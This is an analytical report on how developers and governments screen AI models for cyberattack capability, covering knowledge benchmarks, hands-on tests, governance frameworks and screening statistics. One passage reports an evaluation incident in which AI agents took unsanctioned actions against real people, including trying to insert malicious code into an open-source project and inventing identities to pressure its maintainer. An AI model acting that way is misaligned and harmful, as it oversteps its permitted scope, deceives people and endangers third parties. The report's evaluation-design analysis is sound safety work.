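# Knowledge tests as screens and early warnings for the cyber capabilities of AI models

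## What is a tiered cyber assessment, and why not test every model hands-on?

A tiered cyber assessment is a way to find out which AI models can help people carry out cyberattacks or can carry them out on their own. Evaluators run a short test, called the screen, on many models to decide which of them get a second test that takes much more effort to run. The screen is usually a fixed set of security questions with a cut-off score. Evaluators flag the models that score above the cut-off and give them the second test, in which they have to attack something. They screen out the rest, which get no further testing for the time being.

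Evaluators ultimately want to know whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of attack ability at which its developer or a government has said that it needs further safeguards. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists the thresholds of six companies. Most describe some version of either a model that gives substantial help to attackers with little expertise or a model that can run a whole attack without a human. Meta's first threshold, for example, is the automated compromise, from start to finish, of a company-sized network with patched software and multi-factor login. None of the six companies defines its threshold as a test score. Microsoft's lowest risk level describes a model that can answer questions about security threats but cannot meaningfully plan or execute an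 attack, so a model can have a good deal of security knowledge and still be far below the threshold.

### Questions and attacks

A knowledge test puts questions about security to the model and gives it no system to act on. A standard public example is the security part of WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published it together with parts on biology and chemistry. Every item offers four answers, so guessing yields 25%. An item in the same style, invented for illustration, might run:

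> A C function declares an array of 16 bytes and fills it in a loop that runs from index 0 up to and including index 16. What is wrong with the function?
>
> A. It writes one byte past the end of the array.
> B. It leaves the last byte of the array unset.
> C. It reads memory that the program has already freed.
> D. It can divide by zero.

The answer is A, because the indices of sixteen bytes run from 0 to 15. A scoring program compares the answer key with whichever of the four letters the model assigns the highest probability, so the model does not have to write a sentence.

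Versions of the benchmark differ in size. The security part in general use has 1,987 questions. *Exploration Hacking* (2026), a paper on whether models can resist training, gives the total for the whole benchmark as 3,668. One version of Li and colleagues' own paper counts 2,225 security questions out of 4,157. In that version, nearly two thirds of the security questions concern finding weaknesses and preparing the means to exploit them, which involves reading assembly code, reviewing functions and analyzing captured network traffic. Only 21 concern reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target. This emphasis is deliberate, because finding a flaw in a valuable target and writing the exploit is often the hardest part of an attack.

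The benchmark is called a "proxy" because it tests dangerous knowledge indirectly. To avoid publishing a manual, Li and colleagues wrote questions about components of dangerous knowledge and topics close to it, and left out the most sensitive material. To check that this works for biology, they held back 122 questions too sensitive to release. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after a procedure to remove hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues report no such comparison for security. The security questions also separate models only slightly. In 2024 a small open model, Zephyr-7B, scored 42.9% on them and GPT-4 scored 51.8%, a gap of 9 points, while the two were 25 points apart on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge.

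In a hands-on test, the model works as an agent that runs commands, reads the output and tries again. The simplest format is the capture-the-flag challenge, which evaluators adopted from human hacking competitions. They might set up a small isolated program with the same kind of flaw as in the item above, and place a string of text, the flag, where an ordinary user cannot read it. The model has to find the flaw, work out which input triggers it, and use it to read the flag. AISI (2024), the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave models a Python interpreter, a command line and a file editor for challenges of this type, and added specialised software for the harder ones. Grading is easy because the flag is the same on every attempt.

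A cyber range is a larger test, in which evaluators configure a group of virtual machines like an organisation's network, with different kinds of computer, separate segments and realistic security controls. The model might start on one machine with the goal of reaching a protected file on another. To get there, it has to map the network, break into neighbouring machines and gain higher privileges, and an early mistake can make the whole attempt fail. Even a range doesn't fully reproduce a real attack. The Frontier Model Forum points out that ranges may have no defenders, and that in capture-the-flag challenges the model is told in advance what to look for.

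Results in hands-on tests depend heavily on elicitation, meaning evaluators' efforts to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Developers have no common standard for elicitation, which makes their results hard to compare. Both knowledge tests and hands-on tests also become saturated, meaning that most strong models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. This happens sooner when models' training data includes the questions or published solutions. For example, in spring 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its hands-on tests, a multi-step attack simulation, from beginning to end.

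### What the cheap tier saves

The price difference per item is large. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026), a paper on predicting agents' scores from cheaper questions, estimated the cost of one item with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Multiplying this cost by the number of items gives the cost of a full pass.

| Test | What the model does | Items | Cost per item | Full pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
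| MMLU | Answers general-knowledge questions | 28,084 | $0.006 | about $170 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 2,384 | $0.009 | about $21 |
| SWT-Bench | Writes tests that reproduce software bugs | 430 | $0.98 | about $420 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs bugs in real code | 500 | $1.19 | about $595 |

None of these is a cyber test, so they only indicate the scale of the costs. At MMLU's price per question, the 1,987 security questions in WMDP would cost about $12, or perhaps a few times that, since many contain code and are longer. A repair task costs about 200 times as much as an MMLU question. Newer models have not changed these costs much. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost of one pass over five agentic benchmarks, also without security tasks, for three models current in June 2026. The figures range from $64 to $2,270.

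Sums like these would not deter a large developer from testing one finished model, but eliciting a model's full abilities and building the tests cost more. Giving the agent fewer steps saves money but can make it look less capable. AISI found, partly in joint work with the company Irregular, that models solve more cyber tasks when evaluators let them use more computation, and that evaluators need large budgets to see what recent models can do. The institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as quoted in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A shortened hands-on test is a poor substitute for a screen plus a full hands-on test, because it can understate the abilities of the models that evaluators worry about.

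Hands-on tests also have to be built. No published figure isolates the cost of a cyber range, but AISI said in November 2024 that its test suites, across all the dangers it covers, had taken its staff thousands of hours. A range also has to be replaced once models outgrow it. Song and colleagues rate the setup effort for all four of their agentic benchmarks as high because each needs its own working environment, whereas most question sets need only access to the model. Good questions are expensive to write too, and WMDP cost more than $200,000, or roughly $50 a question. But it was released for free, so later evaluators pay only for the model's answers.

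Testing every model hands-on would mean repeating all of this many times. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often run cyber evaluations before they add safeguards, after they add them, and again as close to release as possible. Training also produces checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, and a new ability may appear in any of them. At MMLU's price, testing twenty checkpoints with security questions would cost about $240, while running SWE-bench Verified on all twenty would cost $12,000. An outside evaluator has even more models to consider, including every developer's models and the versions that other people have retrained from public weights. AISI had tested more than 30 leading models by December 2025, after two years of work. In 2024, it explained that it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art in general capability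 rather than trying to test everything, so it was already sorting models before any hands-on test began.

Hands-on testing can also do harm. In August 2026 AISI disclosed an incident from a routine evaluation in July, in which it had run seven models on two cyber ranges for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the testers had switched off the developers' misuse filters and left internet access open to measure the models at full strength. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other 2. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project and created false identities to press a human maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within about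 an hour of noticing the actions and has found no real-world harm from them.

The institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October, it had tightened its controls on internet access and introduced live monitoring, and it was able to resume most of its evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

A multiple-choice test carries no comparable risk, since the model only outputs a letter. Running one first can make hands-on testing safer, mainly because the score gives evaluators some idea of how capable a model is before they decide how tightly to contain it. Screening also makes testing somewhat safer by reducing the number of hands-on tests, but the models it excuses are the weak ones, whose hands-on tests are probably the least dangerous, and evaluators will flag and test the strong ones anyway.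 AISI has described a mistake of its own that fits the main argument. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

### Gate, precursor signal, safety evidence

People use the same question score for quite different purposes, and it is common to slide from one to another without saying so.

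One use of a knowledge test is to decide which models get hands-on testing. Li and colleagues propose this, writing that a model above a certain WMDP score could be "flagged for more comprehensive evaluation", such as probing by human experts. The knowledge test can err by triggering an unnecessary hands-on test or by leaving a model above the capability threshold unexamined. The second error is far worse, so evaluators can set the cut-off low and accept many false alarms.

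A score can also serve as a precursor signal, an early warning about models that do not exist yet. Evaluators track the score from one generation to the next, expecting it to rise before attack ability does. The time between the two rises is the lead time, in which a developer can prepare safeguards. A late signal leaves the developer too little time to finish safeguards before it has a dangerous model, and a false one diverts effort to a danger that is still far off.

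Finally, a developer can cite a low score as evidence that a model is below the capability threshold and can be released without further protection. This use requires the strongest evidence, because an error would give users access to a dangerous model, possibly with no later test to catch it. Li and colleagues offer some support for it, arguing that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. They also warn that relying on WMDP alone, after removing knowledge from a model, may create a false sense of safety. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives a more general reason for caution, treating a successful test as a lower bound on what a system can do. A failed test does not establish an upper bound. A score close to chance may therefore be a sensible reason not to spend weeks of expert time on a model,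 but it does not show what the model cannot do.

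## Which developers and governments use a cheap first tier, and what do they put in it?

Microsoft, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all run a cheaper round of tests that can lead to a more expensive one, and the EU's code for the largest models lets developers do something similar. In the cheaper round, Microsoft uses benchmarks of general ability, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind use automated hands-on tests. This round rarely consists of security questions. Regulators start from the amount of computation used to train a model.

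### General benchmarks as leading indicators

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, first published in February 2025 and revised in February 2026, has the most explicit tiered assessment. In the first tier, which Microsoft calls a leading indicator assessment, the company runs a set of benchmarks on the model. Any model that shows "frontier capabilities" then goes on to a deeper capability assessment.

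None of the benchmarks is specifically about security. They cover six general abilities:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long texts
- spatial understanding
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

Microsoft treats these abilities as precursors to all five of the dangers it tracks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. One set of results can therefore screen for all five, while security questions would cover only cyberattacks. The last two abilities on the list are also close to those needed in a hands-on cyber test, where an attacking agent has to plan, use tools and write code.

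Microsoft says it chose general benchmarks because they currently provide the most useful leading indicator of dangerous capabilities. It gives no figures to support this, and evidence would be needed to show that they predict attack ability better than security questions do. As evaluations mature, Microsoft intends to move the first tier towards more direct tests of dangerous capabilities, including offensive cyber operations.

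Microsoft uses a benchmark only if it meets three conditions. The best models must typically score below 70% on it. It must measure an advanced ability such as mathematical reasoning, rather than an application such as forecasting financial markets. It must also have enough prompts to average out the randomness in a model's answers.

The 70% rule protects against saturation. If the best existing models score 65%, a much stronger model can score up to 35 points higher, but if they already score 96%, it can gain only 4 points, and a few errors in the answer key could hide the difference. The rule also means that Microsoft has to replace each benchmark with a harder one once the best models pass 70%. Scores on the old and new benchmarks are not directly comparable, so anyone who wants to follow a trend has to run both for a while. Judging by GPT-4's score in 2024, the security questions in WMDP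 would have met the 70% rule, but security knowledge is not among the six abilities.

The condition on the number of prompts matters because scores on smaller sets are noisier. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* prompts right on average, and its answers vary independently from run to run, this variation adds a standard error of at most √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) to its score. For a model that scores 60%, that limit is about 4.9 points with 100 prompts and 1.5 points with 1,000. With 100 prompts, the same model's score could therefore move several points between two runs.

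#### Which models, and when

Microsoft runs the assessment on every model covered by the frontier-model requirements of laws such as the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. It also assesses its own or other companies' models after fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the compute that went into the base model. When Microsoft doesn't know how much compute another company used, it sets the cut-off at a third of 10^25 operations.

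This last rule can miss gains from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning another company's model on exploit code might take only 1% of the original compute, far below the cut-off, and still make the model noticeably better at attacks. General benchmarks might not show the gain either, because the model would have improved mainly at one specialised task.

For models in scope, Microsoft runs the benchmarks at four stages:

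1. during pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data
2. at the end of pre-training
3. after post-training, the later phase that shapes the model's skills and behaviour
4. before deployment

The company tests a model during training, which lets it pause and add protections before the model is finished. It then repeats the tests at least every six months, because fine-tuning and better tools can make a model more capable after its original training.

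#### From a flag to a risk level

Microsoft publishes no score at which a model counts as having frontier capabilities, so the decision to test a model further is at least partly a matter of judgment. Outsiders can't check whether a particular model should have gone on to deeper testing, or work out how many dangerous models the first tier would miss.

Microsoft's deeper assessment has three parts. In the first, evaluators test for the dangerous capability, including through adversarial testing, and record their assumptions and any doubts about the method. The second is elicitation, in which they may fine-tune the model, give it specialised tools or have several copies work together, using resources similar to those the relevant attackers could have. The third is a wider risk assessment, in which Microsoft considers how much the model adds to tools already available, including open-weight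 models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

Microsoft uses the deeper assessment to rate each danger low, medium, high or critical. It may deploy a model rated low or medium with appropriate safeguards. A model rated high or critical needs further review and protections, then another evaluation to confirm that the risk has fallen to medium or below. Microsoft has committed to pausing development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk enough. It repeats the deeper assessment only after a material change, such as users gaining the ability to fine-tune the model.

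Microsoft describes its first-tier benchmarks as an early warning and as a way to avoid burdening the many models it builds for speed and efficiency. It also says that analyzing the technical bottlenecks in an attack helps it "rule out certain scenarios early in the assessment process". Ruling out a scenario needs stronger evidence than the other two uses.

### Automated hands-on tests

OpenAI also tests in two tiers, but even its first-tier cyber tests require the model to attack something. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls the first tier "scalable evaluations". These are automated tests of proxies for a capability threshold, and for each one OpenAI sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached that threshold. The second tier, "deep dives", can include red-teaming by human experts, expert consultations and resource-intensive evaluations by outside organisations.

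OpenAI split its testing this way because advances in reasoning let it improve and release models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It wanted automated tests that could keep up with the releases, and periodic deep dives to check those tests.

OpenAI makes a rough selection even earlier. The framework covers a new or updated deployment only if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. If a model has been found to be below the "High" threshold, a smaller model derived from it ordinarily needs no extra protections, unless there is reason to think the smaller model is significantly more capable.

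Every covered model goes through the scalable evaluations before deployment, and the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders. If no score has crossed its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model is below the capability threshold and recommend no further action, so the assessment can end at this first tier. If a score has crossed, the group can ask for a deep dive or call for safeguards without one.

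This is version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, and it appears to still be in force. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company would revise the framework. But the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still has a section on evaluations for the "Critical" cyber threshold, the higher of the framework's two levels.

#### What the cyber tests contain

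OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the safety testing of three models released that July, lists the tests that counted towards each of its two cyber thresholds. Two tests counted towards High, the level at which a model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. One was a set of 63 capture-the-flag challenges, which the model attempted on a Linux machine with common hacking tools. The other used 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, in which the model had to find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing their source code. OpenAI used no security question set for either threshold.

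Models can also saturate hands-on tests like these. OpenAI had assembled the 63 challenges because models had saturated most of its earlier set, and it picked ones that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved even with a lot of compute. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three new models, then scored 96.7% on them. The two smaller models, Terra and Luna, also passed OpenAI's threshold for High. Under Microsoft's 70% rule, a benchmark would no longer qualify if the best models routinely scored as high as Sol did.

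For the Critical threshold, OpenAI used a much harder test called VulnLMP. Sol spent days searching for unknown flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including browsers, and pursued many lines of investigation in parallel. It found credible leads and turned some into partial exploits, but it did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI counted this as evidence that Sol was below Critical.

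OpenAI then applied Sol's result to Terra and Luna. It reasoned that both are smaller than Sol and less capable on proxy tests such as the capture-the-flag set, so they could not reach a threshold that Sol had not reached. On the capture-the-flag set, Terra scored between GPT-5.5 and Sol, and Luna between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI thus used a less resource-intensive test to exempt two models from a more intensive one, although the lighter test was itself hands-on and OpenAI had already tested Sol, the stronger model. The argument depends on the smaller models having no special strength that the proxy tests miss. The outside cyber evaluations in the system card, by AISI and Irregular, also covered only Sol.

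#### When OpenAI can't rule a threshold out

OpenAI acted on a warning about a later model, Astra, before confirming it. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical capability, based on several days of internal evaluations and the views of experts. It immediately extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security rules to work involving the model. On 1 September, after further evaluations, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold.

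Acting on a flag can delay work. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold in mid-August while OpenAI moved them to more secure systems, and a false alarm would have caused much the same delay. But if OpenAI had waited for confirmation, a model that really was above the threshold would have stayed under weaker controls for the 25 days between the two announcements.

OpenAI makes this caution explicit in a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal obligations. Some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score on them does not show that it has. When OpenAI has been unable to rule a threshold out, it has sometimes treated the model as having crossed it, even without direct evidence. It also regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do,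 which makes it harder to rule a threshold out.

#### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind runs what it calls early warning evaluations on its strongest models. It deliberately sets each alert threshold below the level of capability that it considers dangerous. The alert is meant to go off if a model might reach that level before the next evaluations, so how far below it the threshold should be depends on how fast models improve and how often the company tests them.

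Google DeepMind's cyber evaluations consist of practical challenges. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyber, but the company judged that it had not reached the dangerous level, which it calls cyber uplift level 1. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on protections. The first tier worked here more as an early warning than as a gate, since the alert concerned what later versions of the model might be able to do.

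### Compute and reference models

The filter that takes the least effort is an estimate of training compute, which requires no test. Before training begins, developers can estimate the number of operations by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations. That is just under the threshold of 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. California's act applies from 10^26.

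In its February 2026 report, the Frontier Model Forum suggests using compute as "an initial scope signal" and then comparing the models that qualify with a reference model that evaluators have already assessed. The comparison should show whether general capability has changed materially in a way that is relevant to the danger in question. The Forum says this approach might help, but does not specify which benchmarks to use or how large a change must be to count as material.

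The second step exists because compute is easy to measure but a crude guide to danger. The Forum notes that more training compute doesn't always mean more risk. Missing a dangerous model is a more worrying error for a screen, and a limit based on training compute might do that if developers can improve a model without a major new training run, as OpenAI says they now sometimes can. A comparison with a reference model doesn't help if the compute limit has already excluded the dangerous model from the comparison.

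The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) also combines compute with lighter tests. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Developers who sign it carry out a full risk assessment before they put such a model on the market. Between full assessments, they run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points they define. A trigger point can be a date, a stage of development, an amount of compute or a change in what users can do with the model. Depending on the results, developers may have to widen their assessment or repeat the full one.

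The Code doesn't prescribe a particular test for these occasions, so a developer could use security questions. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. It uses these tests to decide whether the model needs more protection and whether its safety report to the regulator needs updating.

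The Code also has a shortcut for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one whose risks the developer has already assessed in full and found acceptable. To use it, the developer has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
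- It knows of no difference between the models, for instance in their design or safeguards, that could be expected to raise the risk.

If a new model scored two points lower than its reference on four benchmarks and five points higher on a fifth, it would fail the second condition, because the scores are not averaged. The choice of benchmarks is therefore important, since a developer that compared only general reasoning scores could overlook a gain in exploit writing that a good cyber test would be more likely to show.

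A model that qualifies doesn't need the outside evaluation that the Code otherwise expects for that risk. OpenAI also lists the shortcut among its reasons for not updating a model's report at the six-monthly review. OpenAI argued similarly about Terra and Luna, but under its own framework, and each model still had its own cyber tests.

### How governments choose models to test

AISI, which concentrates on the models it expects to be strongest, said in 2024 that question sets were its broadest and fastest form of testing, but that it always combined them with other methods. The question sets were therefore one part of an evaluation, and their scores did not decide whether a model got further testing.

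For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI put those two models and GPT-5.6 Sol, all flagship models, straight onto a simulated company network in which nobody had deliberately planted a way in. A first-tier screen adds little for models this strong, because no plausible score would make hands-on testing unnecessary.

Access also influences the choice. AISI tested Sol before release because OpenAI gave it early access. Evaluators need no such arrangement for an open-weight model once it is released, because they can download the parameters. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, published a joint assessment of one such model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

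The assessment included ExploitBench, a hands-on test of whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. In the version OpenAI describes, the model works on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and earns credit in stages, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its own choosing. Choosing Kimi K3 fits AISI's policy of concentrating on the strongest systems, but it isn't evidence that either institute used a scored screen to select it.

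The United States has also set up a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models before their wider release. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026, and a White House official said it was finished by its deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It is unclear whether benchmark results decide which models the framework covers. Because developers can decline, a high score could at most prompt the government to invite them to take part.

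### Where security knowledge comes in

Developers use security question sets mostly as supporting evidence. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine public benchmarks that its members cite in their reports on cyber risk. Amazon cites CyberMetric and SECURE, and Microsoft cites SecBench. All three consist largely or entirely of questions. Microsoft still uses general benchmarks for its first tier. The Forum recommends basing decisions about capability thresholds on several evaluations, since a single result is unlikely to be enough to decide.

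None of the eight procedures in the table is known to use a test of security knowledge to decide which models get hands-on testing. Li and colleagues proposed flagging models this way, by their WMDP score. The EU Code would allow such a screen in both of its routes, and the American selection rule is unknown.

| Procedure | First tier | Trigger | Timing | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | General capability benchmarks | "Frontier capabilities", with no published score | Four stages, then at least every six months | Deeper capability assessment |
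| OpenAI | Automated tests, hands-on for cyber | Preset indicative thresholds | Before deployment | Safeguards or a deep dive |
| Google DeepMind | Practical cyber challenges | Alert threshold below the dangerous level | At regular intervals | More testing, faster work on protections |
| Frontier Model Forum (proposal) | Compute, then a reference model | Material change in relevant general capability | Not specified | Closer assessment |
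| EU Code, lighter-touch route | Tests of the developer's choice | Results that raise concern | Trigger points set by the developer | Wider or full risk assessment |
| EU Code, "similarly safe or safer" route | Lightweight benchmarks against a reference model | A higher score on any relevant benchmark | When a developer seeks the exemption | No exemption |
| AISI | Judgment of general capability | Likely to match or surpass the state of the art | Before or after release | Hands-on tests combined with other methods |
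| US voluntary framework | Unknown | Unknown | Before wider release | Cyber assessment, if the developer agrees |

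## How can the accuracy of a screen be measured?

Doctors often use a cheap test to decide which patients need an expensive or invasive one. The standard way to measure how well the cheap test works is to give a group of people both tests and count how often the results agree. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, notes that researchers used to call the more trustworthy test the "gold standard" but increasingly prefer "reference standard", because that test can be wrong too. For a screen made of security questions, the natural reference standard is hands-on testing.

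### The two-by-two table

Take an evaluator with 200 models, of which 10 are above the capability threshold. The screen costs $50 per model and a hands-on test costs $20,000. The screen flags 90% of the dangerous models and leaves 70% of the others unflagged. These are made-up figures, and the example assumes that hands-on testing always gives the right answer. Sorting the models by both results gives four groups:

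| | Above the capability threshold | Below the capability threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 (*a*) | 57 (*b*) | 66 |
| Screened out | 1 (*c*) | 133 (*d*) | 134 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Four measures of accuracy follow from the table:

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of dangerous models that the screen flags | *a* / (*a* + *c*) | 9/10 = 90% |
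| Specificity | Share of safe models that it leaves unflagged | *d* / (*b* + *d*) | 133/190 = 70% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged models that are dangerous | *a* / (*a* + *b*) | 9/66 = 14% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of screened-out models that are safe | *d* / (*c* + *d*) | 133/134 = 99.3% |

Sensitivity and specificity use the columns of the first table, so evaluators can calculate them only for models whose true status they know. The predictive values use the rows, and they matter to someone who has a model's screening result and wants to know how far to trust it.

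Screening all 200 models costs $10,000, and testing the 66 flagged models hands-on costs another $1.32 million, for a total of $1.33 million. Testing all 200 hands-on would cost $4 million, so the evaluator saves $2.67 million but misses one dangerous model.

Six out of seven flagged models are false alarms, but each requires only one hands-on test. Trevethan accepts a moderate positive predictive value in medicine when the follow-up test is cheap, quick and not stressful for the patient. Misses are a much bigger problem when a disease is serious, has few symptoms and progresses quickly.

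### What a high negative predictive value is worth

This screen's negative predictive value of 99.3% is high mostly because dangerous models are rare. A developer could truthfully state that 99.3% of the models it screens out are below the capability threshold. But if the evaluator skipped the questions and screened out all 200 models, 190 of them would be below the threshold, so the negative predictive value would still be 95%, even though the sensitivity would be zero.

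The same thing happens with real medical tests. Among the studies that Trevethan compares, a physical examination for carpal tunnel syndrome detected only 5% of cases but had a negative predictive value of 96%. A set of examinations for shoulder pain detected 96% of cases but had a lower negative predictive value, 90%.

The effect of rarity is easy to see if the formula includes the prevalence *p*, the share of models that are dangerous. With Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity:

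> Negative predictive value = Sp(1 − *p*) / [Sp(1 − *p*) + (1 − Se)*p*]

On 20 flagship models, half of them dangerous, the same screen would flag 9 of the 10 dangerous models and screen out 7 of the 10 safe ones. One of the eight models screened out would be dangerous, so the negative predictive value would be 7/8, or 87.5%. A negative predictive value measured on a broad collection of mostly weak models is therefore a poor guide to a leading developer's next flagship. It also goes out of date as more models reach the threshold.

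Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on prevalence in this direct way, and *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes them as generally stable for a given test. Trevethan is more cautious, warning that the people used to assess a test have to match the people it will later screen. This seems particularly relevant to AI, because this year's models may have learned from quite different data than last year's.

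A better way to judge a negative result is to compare the probability that a model is dangerous before and after the screen. In the example, 1 in 20 models is dangerous before screening, compared with 1 in 134 of those that screen negative. The odds fall from 1:19 to 1:133 because a negative result multiplies them by the negative likelihood ratio, (1 − Se)/Sp, which here is 0.1/0.7, or one seventh. For the rule that flags nothing, the ratio is 1, so a negative result doesn't change the odds.

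### When screening pays

Whether saving $2.67 million justifies one miss depends on how much harm the miss does. Böttcher and Felder's *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (2025) works out the costs and benefits of giving patients a second test only if the first is positive. The saving from this order is the cost of the second test multiplied by the probability that the first is negative.

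One example is screening for bowel cancer with a $19 stool test before a $1,400 colonoscopy. The stool test has a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 96%. If 2% of the people screened have cancer, about 5% test positive. Giving colonoscopies only to those people reduces the average cost per person from $1,400 to about $89. But the stool test misses 27% of the cancers, and those patients don't get a colonoscopy that might have found the disease.

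The same reasoning gives a condition for screening AI models. Let *s* be the cost of the screen, *t* the cost of the hands-on test and *L* the average loss from a miss. The probability that the screen flags a model is:

> P(flag) = *p* × Se + (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp)

Testing every model hands-on costs *t* per model. With a screen, the expected cost per model is *s* + P(flag) × *t* + *p*(1 − Se) × *L*, where the last term is the expected loss from misses. Screening is cheaper when:

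> (1 − P(flag)) × *t* − *s* > *p*(1 − Se) × *L*

The left side is the money saved on testing, and the right side is the expected harm. In the example, P(flag) is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.33. The saving is 0.67 × $20,000 − $50 = $13,350 per model, and the expected harm is 0.05 × 0.1 × *L*, or 0.005 × *L*. The two are equal when *L* is $2.67 million, the break-even loss. If *L* is higher, the evaluator would do better to test every model.

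*L* is an average over all misses, including those that never lead to an attack. If a missed model had a 1% chance of enabling an attack that did $1 billion of damage, the average loss would be $10 million, far too much for this screen.

The price of the screen has little effect on the break-even loss. If the screen cost $500 per model instead of $50, the break-even loss would only fall to $2.58 million. If the extra money raised the sensitivity to 95%, the break-even loss would rise to $5.14 million. This favours spending more on the first tier when that catches more dangerous models. It may also be an argument for automated hands-on tests like OpenAI's, provided that they are more sensitive than questions.

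The condition also assumes that the hands-on test would have caught the missed model. If hands-on testing caught only 80% of dangerous models, a miss by the screen would matter somewhat less, because the hands-on test would have missed some of those models anyway. But the whole procedure would be less safe. Böttcher and Felder multiply the two sensitivities, which here gives a combined sensitivity of 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. They assume that the two tests err independently and acknowledge that results may be correlated in practice. A procedure that requires two positive results can never be more sensitive than its first test, whatever the correlation.

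### Where to put the cut-off

A lower cut-off score catches more dangerous models but also causes more false alarms. How low to set it depends on the loss per miss. The table illustrates this with three possible cut-offs for the same 200 models. The middle one is the screen from the example, and the last four columns give the cost of testing plus the expected losses from misses.

| Procedure | Sensitivity / specificity | Average misses | Testing cost | Total if a miss costs $100,000 | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million |
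|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cut-off | 70% / 90% | 3 | $0.53m | $0.83m | $3.53m | $30.5m | $301m |
| Middle cut-off | 90% / 70% | 1 | $1.33m | $1.43m | $2.33m | $11.3m | $101m |
| Low cut-off | 99% / 40% | 0.1 | $2.49m | $2.50m | $2.59m | $3.49m | $12.5m |
| Test every model | no screen | 0 | $4.00m | $4.00m | $4.00m | $4.00m | $4.00m |

If a miss costs $100,000, the high cut-off is cheapest. The middle one is cheapest at $1 million and the low one at $10 million. At $100 million, even a screen that catches 99% of dangerous models costs more than it saves, so the evaluator should test every model. The same logic applies in medicine, where *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* gives sensitivity priority over specificity when a disease is highly contagious or has severe complications.

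The loss from missing a dangerous model is hard to estimate. A popular way to choose a cut-off without an explicit estimate is to pick the one with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this method still implies how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. The two errors count equally only if half the population has the condition being screened for. If 5% of models are dangerous, one miss counts as much as 19 false alarms.

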